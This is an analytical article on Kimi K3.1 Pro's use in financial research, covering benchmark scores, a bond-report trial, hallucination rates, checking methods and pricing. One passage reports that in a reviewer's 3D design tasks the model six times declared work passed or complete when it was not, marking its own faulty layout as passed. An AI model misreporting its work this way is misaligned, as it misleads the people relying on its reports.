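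All of these values look reasonable, even the one with the wrong unit. Only the opposite unit mistake, a debt of $400,000 million, would give an absurd result of about minus $3,961 a share. The two serious mistakes in the last row are the hardest for a reviewer to catch because they almost cancel out. Anyone who compares only the final value with an earlier estimate will conclude that the spreadsheet is fine.

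Source links help here only if the reviewer reads more than the number. The $520 million does appear in last year's filing, and the $1,800 million is Arden's revenue for a full year, so a reviewer has to check the column heading, the unit at the top of the table and the notes to find the mistakes. Checking the half-dozen inputs that most affect the valuation is quicker than checking every figure in the note, and a good agent would list those inputs separately.

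### How K3.1 Pro has handled real companies

For *Kimi K3.1 Pro 深度实测* (2026), a hands-on review for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 李娜 had K3.1 Pro, running in Kimi Work, build a financial model of the toymaker Pop Mart and give a source for every number. The reviewers set their marking criteria beforehand and checked the figures against the company's reports. All 342 figures matched, and the forecasts were all formulas, with no typed-in results.

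This is good evidence that the model can find figures and build a working spreadsheet, although it comes from one company and one attempt. The reviewers did not test research notes, where the model has to interpret the figures. A comparison with past filings also can't show whether Pop Mart's forecast growth was sensible.

In six places elsewhere in the review, all in 3D design tasks, K3.1 Pro reported that something had passed or was complete when it was not. In one task, it had to find the position of a memory-card slot from a technical drawing that gave no measurement for it. The model used the measured position of a nearby hole instead, and the web version's record of its own checks still marked the layout as passed. Taking a number from the neighbouring row of a financial table would be a similar slip, so an analyst should check the figures even when the agent reports that all of them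 are verified.

K3.1 Pro also built an Excel model of the chipmaker Nvidia for 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*. The spreadsheet had linked formulas, several scenarios and an analysis of how the valuation changed under different assumptions. The article is openly enthusiastic and reports no comparison of the figures with Nvidia's filings, so it is mainly useful for showing what the finished product looks like.

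Moonshot's own examples are mainly about time saved. In September it said that a financial model of a commercial space company had taken between half a day and one day of staff time instead of five to seven days. It said a report on quantum technology took about two days instead of 10 to 20, and a 21-page presentation on pet insurance took about two days of staff time instead of seven to ten. Moonshot did not explain how it estimated the original times or how much correction the work needed. These examples predate K3.1 Pro. The newer model may do better, since 邹 reported that it scored 14% higher than K3 on Moonshot's internal test of financial modelling.

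### The CSC Financial trial

The most detailed account of a finance firm using Kimi concerns bond administration, not investment research. CSC Financial acts as a trustee for corporate bonds, looking after bondholders' interests. When something important happens to a company that issued bonds, the trustee may have to publish an interim report for them. Writing these reports is a sensible task to try an agent on because they are frequent and fairly standard.

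CSC Financial built the agent on Kimi's hosted service and connected it to its internal systems. The agent reads the company's announcement, works out which of the bonds under CSC Financial's care are affected and drafts the report. Staff then review the draft and make the decisions. The trial covered more than 60 reports on over 50 issuers and more than 100 outstanding bonds.

Staff time per report fell from about 30 minutes to 10, which saves about 20 hours over 60 reports. Connecting the agent to the existing systems took three working days instead of the planned two months. Moonshot expects further projects to be easier because they can reuse the same gateway and its compliance checks.

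The trial measured how long staff spent on drafting. Moonshot did not report how many errors the drafts contained, how many of them staff caught, or how long colleagues or compliance officers spent on later checks. An error in one of these reports could mean misdescribing the event or leaving out a bond, and the owners of an omitted bond might not learn of something that affects them.

It is unclear how much checking the 10 minutes include. Moonshot's announcement refers to the staff time needed to produce a report, while 华尔街见闻's *中信建投与Kimi合作，探索大模型接入券商工作流的合规路径* calls it processing time. If the figure includes the review, staff may have saved some of the 20 minutes by checking less carefully, and if it does not, the total saving is smaller than 67%. Counts of the corrections made to each draft and the errors left in the published reports would have shown which was the case.

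The result is weak evidence of how K3.1 Pro would do on a valuation, because the trial finished before Moonshot released the model and the agent had to extract facts and follow a template, without making a forecast. It is better evidence for the package, since the agent worked with a real firm's systems and permissions.

### Who uses it

Moonshot says that dozens of financial institutions use its products or are developing finance tools with it. Besides CSC Financial, 张 names the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the investment bank CICC and the fund manager E Fund. 凤凰网 adds the venture capital firms HongShan (formerly Sequoia China) and ZhenFund.

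The customers and partners Moonshot names come from several parts of Chinese finance, but the list doesn't show how much they use Kimi. Moonshot counts institutions that use the models directly, subscribe to the enterprise version, use the Kimi Work app or build something jointly with it, so a bank with a small pilot would be listed alongside a fund whose analysts use Kimi every day. Moonshot described a particular task and its results for only one of them, CSC Financial.

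### What rival companies offer

American AI companies sell a similar combination of a general model, financial data and prepared instructions. S&P Global supplies several of these companies, and its AI company Kensho makes a plugin for agents such as Claude Cowork, Anthropic's counterpart to Kimi Work. According to Kensho's *S&P Global brings financial skills to AI agents with new plugin*, the plugin includes skills for writing one-page company profiles and summarizing deals in an industry, and firms can adapt these skills to their needs.

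S&P Global (2026) provides its data to OpenAI's ChatGPT through an MCP server, for tasks such as valuing listed companies and finding takeover targets. OpenAI also offers a plugin from the data company Daloopa, which supplies companies' financial figures with links to the original sources. Google introduced a Financial Research Agent for its Gemini Enterprise service in August. Deutsche Bank (2026) helped set the agent's requirements as a "key design partner" and says it is meant to turn company and market information into traceable insights.

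Kimi is therefore not alone in offering traceable figures, MCP connections and S&P's data. Its Chinese sources, such as Wind and East Money, and its skills for local work, such as Hong Kong listings, are more distinctive. Kimi Code users need no separate account for the data and pay for each query with their plan's credits, whereas S&P Global's ChatGPT app requires access separate from a customer's usual S&P Capital IQ login. A firm that already pays for S&P data could come closer to isolating the difference between the models by asking Kimi, Claude and ChatGPT to value the same company and comparing their spreadsheets.

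## How well it does on financial and office work

Moonshot's best public evidence of K3.1 Pro's ability in finance is the model's score on OfficeQA Pro v2, which tests how well models answer questions from scanned financial documents. K3.1 Pro scored 64.4%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (62.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (54.4%), according to the launch figures that Franzen collected. 邹 reported that this was the highest score at the time.

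The test covers the first part of an analyst's job, finding figures and reconciling them. It uses US government accounts and includes no company valuations or research notes.

### What OfficeQA Pro v2 tests

Databricks, an American data and AI company, built the test from the US Treasury's accounts of federal income and spending. According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, the collection has about 1,400 PDF files and 120,000 pages, dating from 1793 to 2024. That is roughly 80 times what fits in K3.1 Pro's context window, so the model has to search for the right pages. Clerks in the 1790s listed payments to individuals and wrote "do." for "ditto". Later accounts use dense tables, and the names, units and reporting years change from one period to the next. The Treasury also revised many figures after publishing them.

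AI agents wrote the questions. Databricks' software picked a period, a topic, a method of analysis and a number of documents, and an agent searched the accounts for a question that fitted these choices. Other agents then tried to solve it from scratch. People reviewed the remaining questions and kept only those with one clearly correct answer. Databricks also removed any question that a model could answer from memory or from the web alone. The final 90 questions need evidence from 6.7 documents on average, and one needs 24.

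In one of the easier questions, the model must add up what John Jay, the first Chief Justice, earned in the second half of 1793 and list the payment warrant numbers. The relevant page lists four payments to Jay, but only those from July and November count.

A harder question is to fit a straight line to Medicare spending in the financial years 1990 to 1994 and give the average yearly increase. The model needs five annual reports, and it must use the latest revised figure for each year. With five evenly spaced years, the slope of the best-fitting line is

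b = (−2y₁ − y₂ + y₄ + 2y₅) / 10

where y₁ to y₅ are the spending figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending was $100,000 million, $110,000 million, $125,000 million, $140,000 million and $160,000 million. The average increase is then $15,000 million a year. A model that uses an unrevised figure of $158,000 million for the last year gets $14,600 million.

Databricks accepts only exact answers, so the second answer scores zero even though it is off by less than 3%. This strictness suits finance, but it applies only to the final answer. The figure for the third year, 1992, doesn't affect the result, so a model could misread it and still get full marks.

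### How much the lead is worth

Each of the 90 questions is worth 1.1 percentage points, so the three scores correspond to 58 correct answers for K3.1 Pro, 56 for Opus 5.5 and 49 for Astra. A lead of two questions is too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better than Opus. Even if the two models had disagreed on only two questions, with equal chances of being right on each, one model or the other would have gotten both right half of the time.

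The nine-question lead over Astra is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how many questions only one of the two models solved. Luck is an unlikely explanation if K3.1 Pro alone solved ten questions and Astra alone solved one, but it could easily explain a split of 25 to 16.

The choice of harness can matter much more than the gap between these models. Databricks ran five models in their makers' usual software, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and then in its own agent, Genie. Average accuracy rose from 26% to 50%. Genie starts from pages that Databricks has already converted into structured text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Fable 5 tended to get stuck repeatedly trying to read many documents. It scored 14.4 points higher in Genie.

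According to Maier, Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets the model reason longest before it answers, and mostly in Claude Code. Moonshot took rivals' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' blogs and system cards (the reports that developers publish about their models), and its own runs, so the models may have worked with different tools and instructions. An analyst who chooses a lower effort setting may also get worse answers than the score suggests.

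Moonshot gave a score of zero to rival runs that had looked up the reference answers online. It needed some rule like this because Databricks has put the test on a public website, and testers can't turn off web access when about a tenth of the questions require information from the web. But Moonshot was judging its competitors in a comparison that its own model won by two questions, so two zeroed answers would account for Opus's deficit.

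K3.1 Pro's 64.4% is still a reasonable result. The winner of a contest that Databricks held for 11 academic teams scored 63.3%, or 57 of the 90 questions, with an agent designed for the test. K3.1 Pro did about as well, apparently in a general programming tool, but it got 32 questions wrong. According to Databricks, the models it tested typically misread pages, mixed up figures from periods with different accounting rules, or misunderstood which agencies or categories a figure covered. The last two mistakes are also easy to make when reading a company's accounts.

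### What K3 could already do

In July, Moonshot reported that K3 scored 63.3% on the original OfficeQA Pro. K3.1 Pro's 64.4% on v2 looks like almost no progress, but v2 is much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored about the same as K3 on the original (63.2%) in Moonshot's July comparison, but only 33.3% on v2 in Databricks' tests, again in Codex. If K3 would have dropped as far, K3.1 Pro's real improvement is closer to 30 points than to one. This estimate is rough because the two companies may have prepared the documents differently. In July, Moonshot supplied only page images, with no machine-readable text.

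The original test has 133 questions on 89,000 pages of Treasury Bulletins. In March, Databricks AI Research's *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reported that the latest agents averaged 34.1% and none scored above 50%. By July, five of the six models in Moonshot's comparison scored above 60%. Databricks built v2 partly to find out whether such gains would carry over to unfamiliar documents.

Moonshot AI also listed K3's results on other tests of finance and office work in July:

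| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| CorpFin v2 | 71.6 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | 34.8 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| APEX-Agents | 41.0 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

K3 was already close to the best models on all of these except OfficeQA Pro, where Fable 5 led by 6.6 points. But K3 was not always reliable. It had the top score on SpreadsheetBench 2 with only 34.8%.

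Of the tests here, APEX-Agents most resembles professional work. Richards, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) built it from 480 tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Agents have to complete the tasks using realistic files and software. The best of the first eight agents tested completed 24.0% of the tasks, with one attempt at each. Six months later, K3 scored 41.0%, a large improvement, though it still failed more than half the tasks.

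Scores on Finance Agent v2 and CorpFin v2 would most directly show whether the October training helped with finance. Vals AI, an outside testing company, runs both benchmarks and had already tested K3. Neither 邹 nor Maier gives a K3.1 Pro score on either.

### Moonshot's own finance tests

Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with K3 on three internal tests. According to 邹, K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by 14% in financial modelling, 20% in financial research and about 4.2 times in business operation. 宋思杭, a reporter for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the business operation test as a simulation of running a business.

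These are relative gains, which differ from percentage points. Moonshot published both scores for one of its coding tests, Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, where K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro 61.2%. The difference is 5.25 percentage points, but it is also a relative gain of 9.4%, because 5.25 is 9.4% of 55.95. For the finance tests, 邹 and Maier report no underlying scores. A 20% gain in research could correspond to any of these invented examples:

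| K3's score | K3.1 Pro's score | Gain in percentage points | Tasks K3.1 Pro still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 2 | 88% |
| 40% | 48% | 8 | 52% |
| 75% | 90% | 15 | 10% |

A bank could give real work to the model in the last row, with some checking. The model in the first row would be almost useless, even though its improvement is also 20%.

The gain in business operation is even harder to interpret. If the test is scored from 0 to 100, K3 can't have scored more than about 24, since 4.2 times anything higher would be over 100. If the score is the simulated business's profit, there is no such limit, and the gain could be a rise from $500 to $2,100. The Chinese wording could also mean that the score rose by 4.2 times, to 5.2 times K3's result. A multiple this large probably means that K3 did badly. Running a business is also different from researching one, so this gain may be the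 least relevant of the three to an analyst, even though it is the most impressive.

The 14% and 20% gains are smaller and more believable as effects of further training. 宋思杭 cautions that the internal results still need outside confirmation. 新智元 gives no scores, but reports that K3.1 Pro did better than K3 and came second on Frontier Finance, a test that covers investment work from choosing companies to analysing their earnings.

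### Independent tests of office work

Artificial Analysis has run its own tests of both K3 and K3.1 Pro, under conditions that Moonshot does not choose. These tests cover office work in general, so they can show whether the model has improved at the kind of task that finance involves, but not whether it has improved more in finance than elsewhere.

One of them, GDPval-AA, uses tasks from fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Models produce documents, spreadsheets or diagrams, and a language model compares two answers to the same task. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Franzen reports that K3 had a rating of 1,534 and K3.1 Pro has 1,846. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of comparisons that the first model wins:

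P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first model's rating minus the second's. For K3.1 Pro against K3, d is 312, so P is about 0.86. The judge should prefer K3.1 Pro's work in about 86% of comparisons. The same calculation works for other models, using ratings from Franzen and from the table that 问舟 published when the weights came out:

| K3.1 Pro against | Opponent's rating | Difference | Expected wins for K3.1 Pro |
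|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | −20 | 47% |
| Meta's Muse Wonder | 1,857 | −11 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,754 | +92 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | 1,746 | +100 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,573 | +273 | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 1,534 | +312 | 86% |

K3.1 Pro scores much higher than K3 on GDPval-AA and is practically level with the two leading models. But an expected win rate doesn't measure accuracy, since one of two spreadsheets still wins when both contain a wrong revenue figure. Astra's low rating is another reason to treat the results with care. Astra ranks below DeepSeek's much smaller Flash model on GDPval-AA, yet it beat that model by 41.8% to 37.7% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex agent tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 43.2% on that test. GDPval-AA may partly reward thorough, well-presented files, which are useful in an office but can still contain wrong numbers.

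AA-Briefcase tasks are more like long research projects, and K3.1 Pro does less well on them. The tasks span thousands of complex input files, and Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. The rating combines the share of marking criteria that a model meets with comparisons of its analysis and presentation. In 问舟's table, K3.1 Pro has 1,678 points, about the same as Claude Fable 5.1 (1,672) but well below Opus 5.5 (1,803). By the formula above, K3.1 Pro would win only about a third of comparisons with Opus. For someone choosing a model to turn a folder of files into a report, this gap matters more than a two-question lead on OfficeQA.

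On AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on sequences of actions in business software, K3.1 Pro scored 73%, compared with 58% for K3 and 70% for Opus 5.5. One would expect an improvement like the 15 percentage points over K3 from the extra reinforcement learning.

On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Artificial Analysis gives K3.1 Pro 31% and Opus 5.5 26%, while Moonshot reports 85.7% and 83.9%. Moonshot let the models use Python, which would help with calculations and with enlarging parts of a page. The scoring probably differs too. Artificial Analysis uses an "all-pass" score, which gives credit for a task only if the model meets every criterion. A model with an 86% chance of meeting each of eight criteria would meet all eight only about 30% of the time, so both sets of results could reflect much the same ability.

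The stricter score is more useful to an analyst because one wrong input can spoil a whole valuation. K3.1 Pro scores 31% by that standard, which means it fails more than two-thirds of the tasks, as does Opus.

K3.1 Pro seems to depend on tools more than Opus does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Artificial Analysis scored Opus at 61% and K3.1 Pro at 52%. When Moonshot ran the exam with tools, K3.1 Pro scored 70.0% and Opus 67.7%. The comparison is only suggestive because the testers differ, but it is a reason to give K3.1 Pro search and a spreadsheet for financial work rather than rely on its training alone.

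### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines ten tests, including the four office tests above. K3.1 Pro scores 55 on it, and K3 scores 44. 宋思杭 puts October's two Chinese Flash models at about 45 for DeepSeek's and 43 for MiniMax's.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 when it came out in July. It has since changed its index, and K3 scores 44 on the new version. K3 itself did not get worse, and K3.1 Pro is not weaker than K3. New versions of individual tests can also change results considerably. K3's GDPval-AA rating fell from 1,668 on version 2 in July to 1,534 on version 2.1, while its AutomationBench-AA score rose from 53% to 58%. The gap is extreme on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on programming tasks. Moonshot reported 88.3% for K3 on version 2.1 in July, whereas Artificial Analysis measured 13% on version 4.0.

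K3.1 Pro scores 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a gain of 54 percentage points. If all ten tests counted equally, this one would account for 5.4 points of the model's 11-point gain on the index. The actual weights may differ, but much of the increase comes from programming. Gains on several other tests are small. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the score rose from 59% to 61%. The 11-point gain is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has improved for analysts.

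Artificial Analysis also has a Finance & Accounting Index, which uses seven of the tests in its general index and leaves out Terminal-Bench, SciCode and a physics test. K3.1 Pro's rank on this index would be more relevant to a bank than its general rank, though it would still mostly measure general office skills.

K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the general index at launch, three points behind the leader. PYMNTS reported on 29 October that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, which would have moved K3.1 Pro down to fifth. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If both scored higher than K3.1 Pro, it is now seventh at best. The OfficeQA comparison is also out of date, since it includes none of these three models.

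### Results from users and reviewers

Benchmarks have fixed tasks, but Agent Arena ranks agents on sessions with real users, who change their minds, leave out information and complain. It tracks whether users confirm that a task is finished, praise or criticise the work, or have to correct the agent, and how often the agent's commands fail. It uses these signals to estimate how much better or worse each model does than the average.

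问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro did 5.1% better than average across more than 17,500 long sessions, compared with 0.9% for K3. It ranked 13th overall and first among open-weight models, both in general and in the work-task category. Its balance of praise over complaints rose from 1.3% to 7.7%. On tasks that users explicitly confirmed as successful, its result was 3.9%, only fourth among open models. Users may have liked how it worked more than the outcome, or they may not have bothered to confirm success.

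Kimi K3.1 Pro's thirteenth place on Agent Arena doesn't contradict its fourth place on the Intelligence Index, because the rankings measure different things. The Agent Arena result also covers every kind of work, from writing emails to fixing programs, so the model could be better or worse at finance than its overall rank suggests.

Few reviewers have tested K3.1 Pro on finance so far. In the most careful trial, Leiphone's, it made no errors on Pop Mart's figures, but it answered 32 of 90 OfficeQA questions wrong. Accumulated errors help explain the difference. If a question needs seven figures and the model gets each one right 94% of the time, it gets all seven right only about 65% of the time, which is close to K3.1 Pro's actual OfficeQA score. The reports of one modern company are also much easier to read than OfficeQA's two centuries of Treasury accounts. An analyst can expect results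 closer to Leiphone's with recent, well-formatted filings, and closer to OfficeQA's with old scans or several changes in accounting rules.

Other reviews appeared within hours. The Chinese technology site ifanr tested the model overnight on coding, 3D work, and financial research and modelling, and published its review the same morning. Its reviewers had time to see whether a spreadsheet looked professional, but hardly enough to check its figures against the filings.

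Franzen reported an allegation on X that the publicity for K3.1 Pro involved paid influencers. The allegation is unproven, and it concerns social media posts, not test results. Much of the online excitement had little to do with finance. ifanr reported that examples from an anonymous model called Kibitz, which turned out to be K3.1 Pro, had filled social media feeds in the days before the launch, and the example it showed was an animated pelican riding a bicycle.

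## How often it states something false

A factual error usually does more harm in a research note than in an essay because readers put the note's figures into their own calculations. For example, the invented pump maker Arden turns 10% of its revenue into free cash flow. If the model mistakenly takes this percentage from a rival's filing and uses 14%, its valuation of Arden rises from $35.29 a share to about $51, with no other changes. If the shares trade at $40, the error makes an expensive stock look cheap. Readers have little reason to doubt the 14% because it is plausible and appears in a real filing.

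A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In a research note, this could be an invented fact, such as a $900 million order backlog that Arden never reported. It could also be a real figure from the wrong period or company, like the rival's 14%. A citation is false if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. A faulty calculation gets a wrong result from correct inputs.

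The University of Hong Kong's business school describes two false answers from its tests of AI models. In one, a model supplied academic references with authors, years and titles, and a manual check found that all of them were fake. In the other, a model was asked which weekday Chinese New Year fell on in 2020. It used 4 February instead of the correct date, Saturday 25 January, then correctly calculated that 4 February was a Tuesday and presented that answer as verified.

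### Moonshot's stress test

Moonshot measured factual accuracy with an internal test called Kimi Hallu Bench Hard. The company asked questions designed to make models make errors, split the answers into individual claims and counted the false ones, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch. The article reports that the share of claims that were false fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro.

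These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because Moonshot deliberately chose difficult prompts. Maier points out that the company itself warned of this. HKU Business School uses one such kind of prompt, a question that contains an obvious factual error or a made-up event. A finance version might ask why Arden's revenue fell last quarter when it had risen. A model that accepts the premise will invent reasons for the fall. Analysts seldom ask questions like this on purpose, so K3.1 Pro's error rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

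The improvement over K3 is large, but its exact size depends on how Moonshot built the test. If the company picked questions partly because K3 had failed them, almost any other model would look better. A model can also lower its error rate by padding its answers. If three of an answer's 20 claims are false, adding 20 safe, obvious statements cuts the rate from 15% to 7.5%, but the reader still gets the same three errors. Neither 邹 nor Maier reports how many claims the two models made per answer.

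A claim-level rate also weights all claims equally, so a wrong founding year counts as much as a wrong debt figure, although only the debt figure affects the valuation. A true claim with a false citation might not count as an error.

Some Chinese market news misreported the 8.3% as a finance result. On 26 October, 中财网's *Kimi K3.1 Pro发布引爆AI应用链 月之暗面成国产大模型落地先锋* (2026) reported that the error rate in financial research had fallen to 8.3%. The number is right, but it comes from the stress test of factual accuracy, which 邹 lists separately from Moonshot's three finance tests. The results are easy to mix up because 邹 gives both sets in the same paragraph.

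The closest public figure for finance comes from OfficeQA Pro v2, where K3.1 Pro failed 36% of the questions. That rate is per question, and one question may need many correct figures, so it can't replace the 8.3% either.

### Errors in a note with 50 claims

A short research note might contain 50 factual claims. If each claim has the same chance p of being false, and the errors are independent of one another, then for n claims:

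expected number of errors = n × p

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

At 8.3%, the expected number is 50 × 0.083, or about 4, and the chance of no errors is 0.917⁵⁰, or about 1.3%. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Error rate per claim | Expected errors in 50 claims | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 23.4% (K3 in the stress test) | 11.7 | 0.0002% |
| 8.3% (K3.1 Pro in the stress test) | 4.15 | 1.3% |
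| 0.5% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 95% |

If 0.5% of claims are false, 22% of notes will contain at least one false claim. A firm that publishes 20 such notes a week would expect to print about five false claims in that time. For 95% of notes to contain no false claims, the model could get only about one claim in a thousand wrong.

The 0.5% error rate is an illustration, but Leiphone's test on the toymaker Pop Mart gives a rough idea of what is realistic. All 342 figures in the test matched the company's reports. That result would be practically impossible with an 8.3% chance of error per figure, but would happen about 18% of the time with a 0.5% chance. At an error rate of about 0.9%, the probability of a perfect result drops to 5%, so a much higher rate is unlikely to have produced it. This applies only to copying figures, not to explaining them.

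In practice, errors tend to cluster. If the model misreads Arden's net debt, then the debt figure, the value per share and the comparison with the market price are all wrong. Suppose the 50 claims form ten groups of five, and each group depends on a single input, so that one wrong input makes all five claims false. With an 8.3% chance of error per input, the average is still about four false claims per note, but the chance of no errors rises from 1.3% to 42%. Notes with errors have about seven false claims each. With a 0.5% chance, 95% of notes have no errors and the rest have about five false claims each.

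Clustering therefore means that more notes are free of errors, but those with errors have more of them. A reviewer who finds one false claim should trace it back to its input and look for other claims that depend on the same input. Errors can also cluster by company. A bank that tests the model on businesses with simple accounts may find almost no mistakes, then find several in its first note on a company that has just restated its results.

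### When the model does not know

K3 did much worse on another measure of hallucination. In July, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 51% for K3 on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge in many fields. K3's predecessor, K2.6, had a rate of 39%, although K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for K2.6.

A model can answer a question on this test correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong guesses among the questions to which the model doesn't know the answer:

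hallucination rate = W / (W + D)

Here W is the number of wrong answers and D is the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers don't appear in the formula, so a model that got 99 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last one would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 1% of its answers were false.

The test also has an overall index. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, it rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. It works out as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The published rates are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened with every 100 questions:

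| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 46 |
| Wrong | 26 | 28 |
| Declined | 41 | 26 |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Share of attempted answers that were wrong | 44% | 37% |
| Published index | +6 | +18 |

K3 gave only slightly more wrong answers than K2.6. Its hallucination rate rose mainly because it declined far fewer questions, which made the rate's denominator smaller. When it answered, it was right more often than K2.6.

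The higher rate is still a reason for analysts to be cautious, because when K3 lacked the right answer, it guessed wrongly about half the time instead of saying that it didn't know. According to Artificial Analysis, K2.6 did this less often and K2.5 more often, at 65%. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily guess less when it lacks the answer. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

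The 51% can't be compared with K3.1 Pro's 8.3% because the two rates come from different models and different questions, and use different denominators. Even for K3 alone, the two tests give 51% and 23.4%. 字母榜 calls the 8.3% a hallucination rate too, which makes it easier to confuse with the 51%.

K3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience would show whether the October training made it decline to answer more often. The test is one of the ten behind its Intelligence Index score of 55, but the hallucination rate can't be calculated from that total. The fall to 8.3% doesn't settle the question either, because a model can make fewer false claims by declining more often or by answering more questions correctly. A model can answer more questions correctly and still have a higher hallucination rate, as K3 does. Artificial Analysis also charts a "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus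 the hallucination rate, so K3's 51% appears there as 49%.

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, whereas an analyst's agent can look figures up. The same weakness can appear when a lookup fails. The technology research site AIMultiple tests for this by asking about a measure, such as carbon emissions, that one company's document doesn't mention but other companies' documents in the same collection do. The testers search that document for three to eight variants of the term, discard the question if any appears, and check the remaining questions by hand. The model scores only if it answers "not mentioned". A bank could build the same test from its own files to see how often K3.1 Pro gives another company's figure instead.

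### Which checks catch which errors

Source links and recomputation each miss at least one kind of error. A second model or a human reviewer can catch all four, but the model is less dependable:

| Error | Source link | Recomputation in code | Second model | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Yes, if somebody opens it | No | Often | Yes, with the source |
| Figure from the wrong period or company | Only if the reader checks the labels | No | Sometimes | Yes, with the source |
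| False citation | Yes, if somebody opens it | No | Yes, if it can read the source | Yes, with the source |
| Faulty calculation | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, but slowly |

A simple program can do part of the checking by opening every source link and searching the document for the figure. This exposes references that don't exist and numbers that aren't in the cited filing. The program would still accept the rival's 14%, because that number is in the rival's filing. To catch this mistake, it has to compare the company, period and unit as well, which is fairly easy when the figure comes from a database that labels each entry, and much harder when it comes from a scanned table.

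A program can check every calculation in the note by redoing it from the note's inputs. If the spreadsheet gives $35.29 a share and the note gives $35.92, the program will find the swapped digits. It can't check whether the inputs are right, and a correct calculation can make a wrong input look more trustworthy, as it did with the date of the Chinese New Year.

Analysts who use Kimi through the API may have to set up this check themselves. Moonshot AI's *Frequently Asked Questions and Solutions*, which predates K3, explains that the Kimi chat service includes tools such as a calculator but that the API doesn't provide them by default. Moonshot AI's help topics for the API include one titled "The Kimi model makes numerical calculation errors". A newer model may make fewer of these errors, but a bank still has little reason to let any language model do arithmetic without a calculator.

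A second model can check whether the cited page supports each claim. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, and somebody corrects every error it finds. In a note with 50 claims and an error rate of 8.3%, it would flag about three false claims and two true ones. The chance that the corrected note has no errors would rise from 1.3% to 43%. If the second model tends to misread the same tables as the first and catches only 40% of false claims, the chance would rise to just 8%. A model from another developer is therefore a better choice than another copy of K3.1 Pro, which reported in Leiphone's 3D tasks that its own faulty work had passed. It also helps to give the second model the claim and the source without the first model's reasoning, so that it has to find the figure itself.

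As the first model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the second model's flags are false alarms. If the first model's error rate were 0.5%, the second would raise about 12 false alarms for every real error it caught. Reviewers who keep finding that flagged claims are correct may stop checking the flags.

At two minutes a claim, a human reviewer needs an hour and 40 minutes to check a research note with 50 claims. Checking ten at random takes 20 minutes, but if the note contains four errors, the reviewer has a 40% chance of missing all of them. It is better to spend the 20 minutes first on the inputs that most affect the valuation and then on a sample of the remaining claims.

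These error rates don't cover assumptions, such as Arden growing 3% a year forever, so the reviewer also has to judge whether those are reasonable.

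## What it costs and what open weights allow

The tokens for a research note written with K3.1 Pro may cost less than a dollar, so for most analysts the price matters less than the time spent checking and correcting the note. Price matters more to a firm that runs thousands of tasks a day. Such a firm can also consider running the model on its own computers.

Moonshot charges API customers per million tokens. New input is text the model processes for the first time. Cached input is text from an earlier request that Moonshot's servers have kept in processed form. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning. The K3.1 Pro prices below come from Franzen, and the K3 prices come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained*.

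| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3 for all three kinds of token. Highspeed costs twice as much as the standard version, except for cached input, which costs the same.

### The cost of a research task

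Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens of filings and other documents in seven equal portions. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends everything it has already read again each time. Over the whole task, the repeated text adds up to another 300,000 tokens, which Moonshot bills as cached input. If the model writes 30,000 tokens, the cost is

cost = (new input × price + cached input × price + output × price) / 1,000,000

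| | New input (100,000) | Cached input (300,000) | Output (30,000) | Total |
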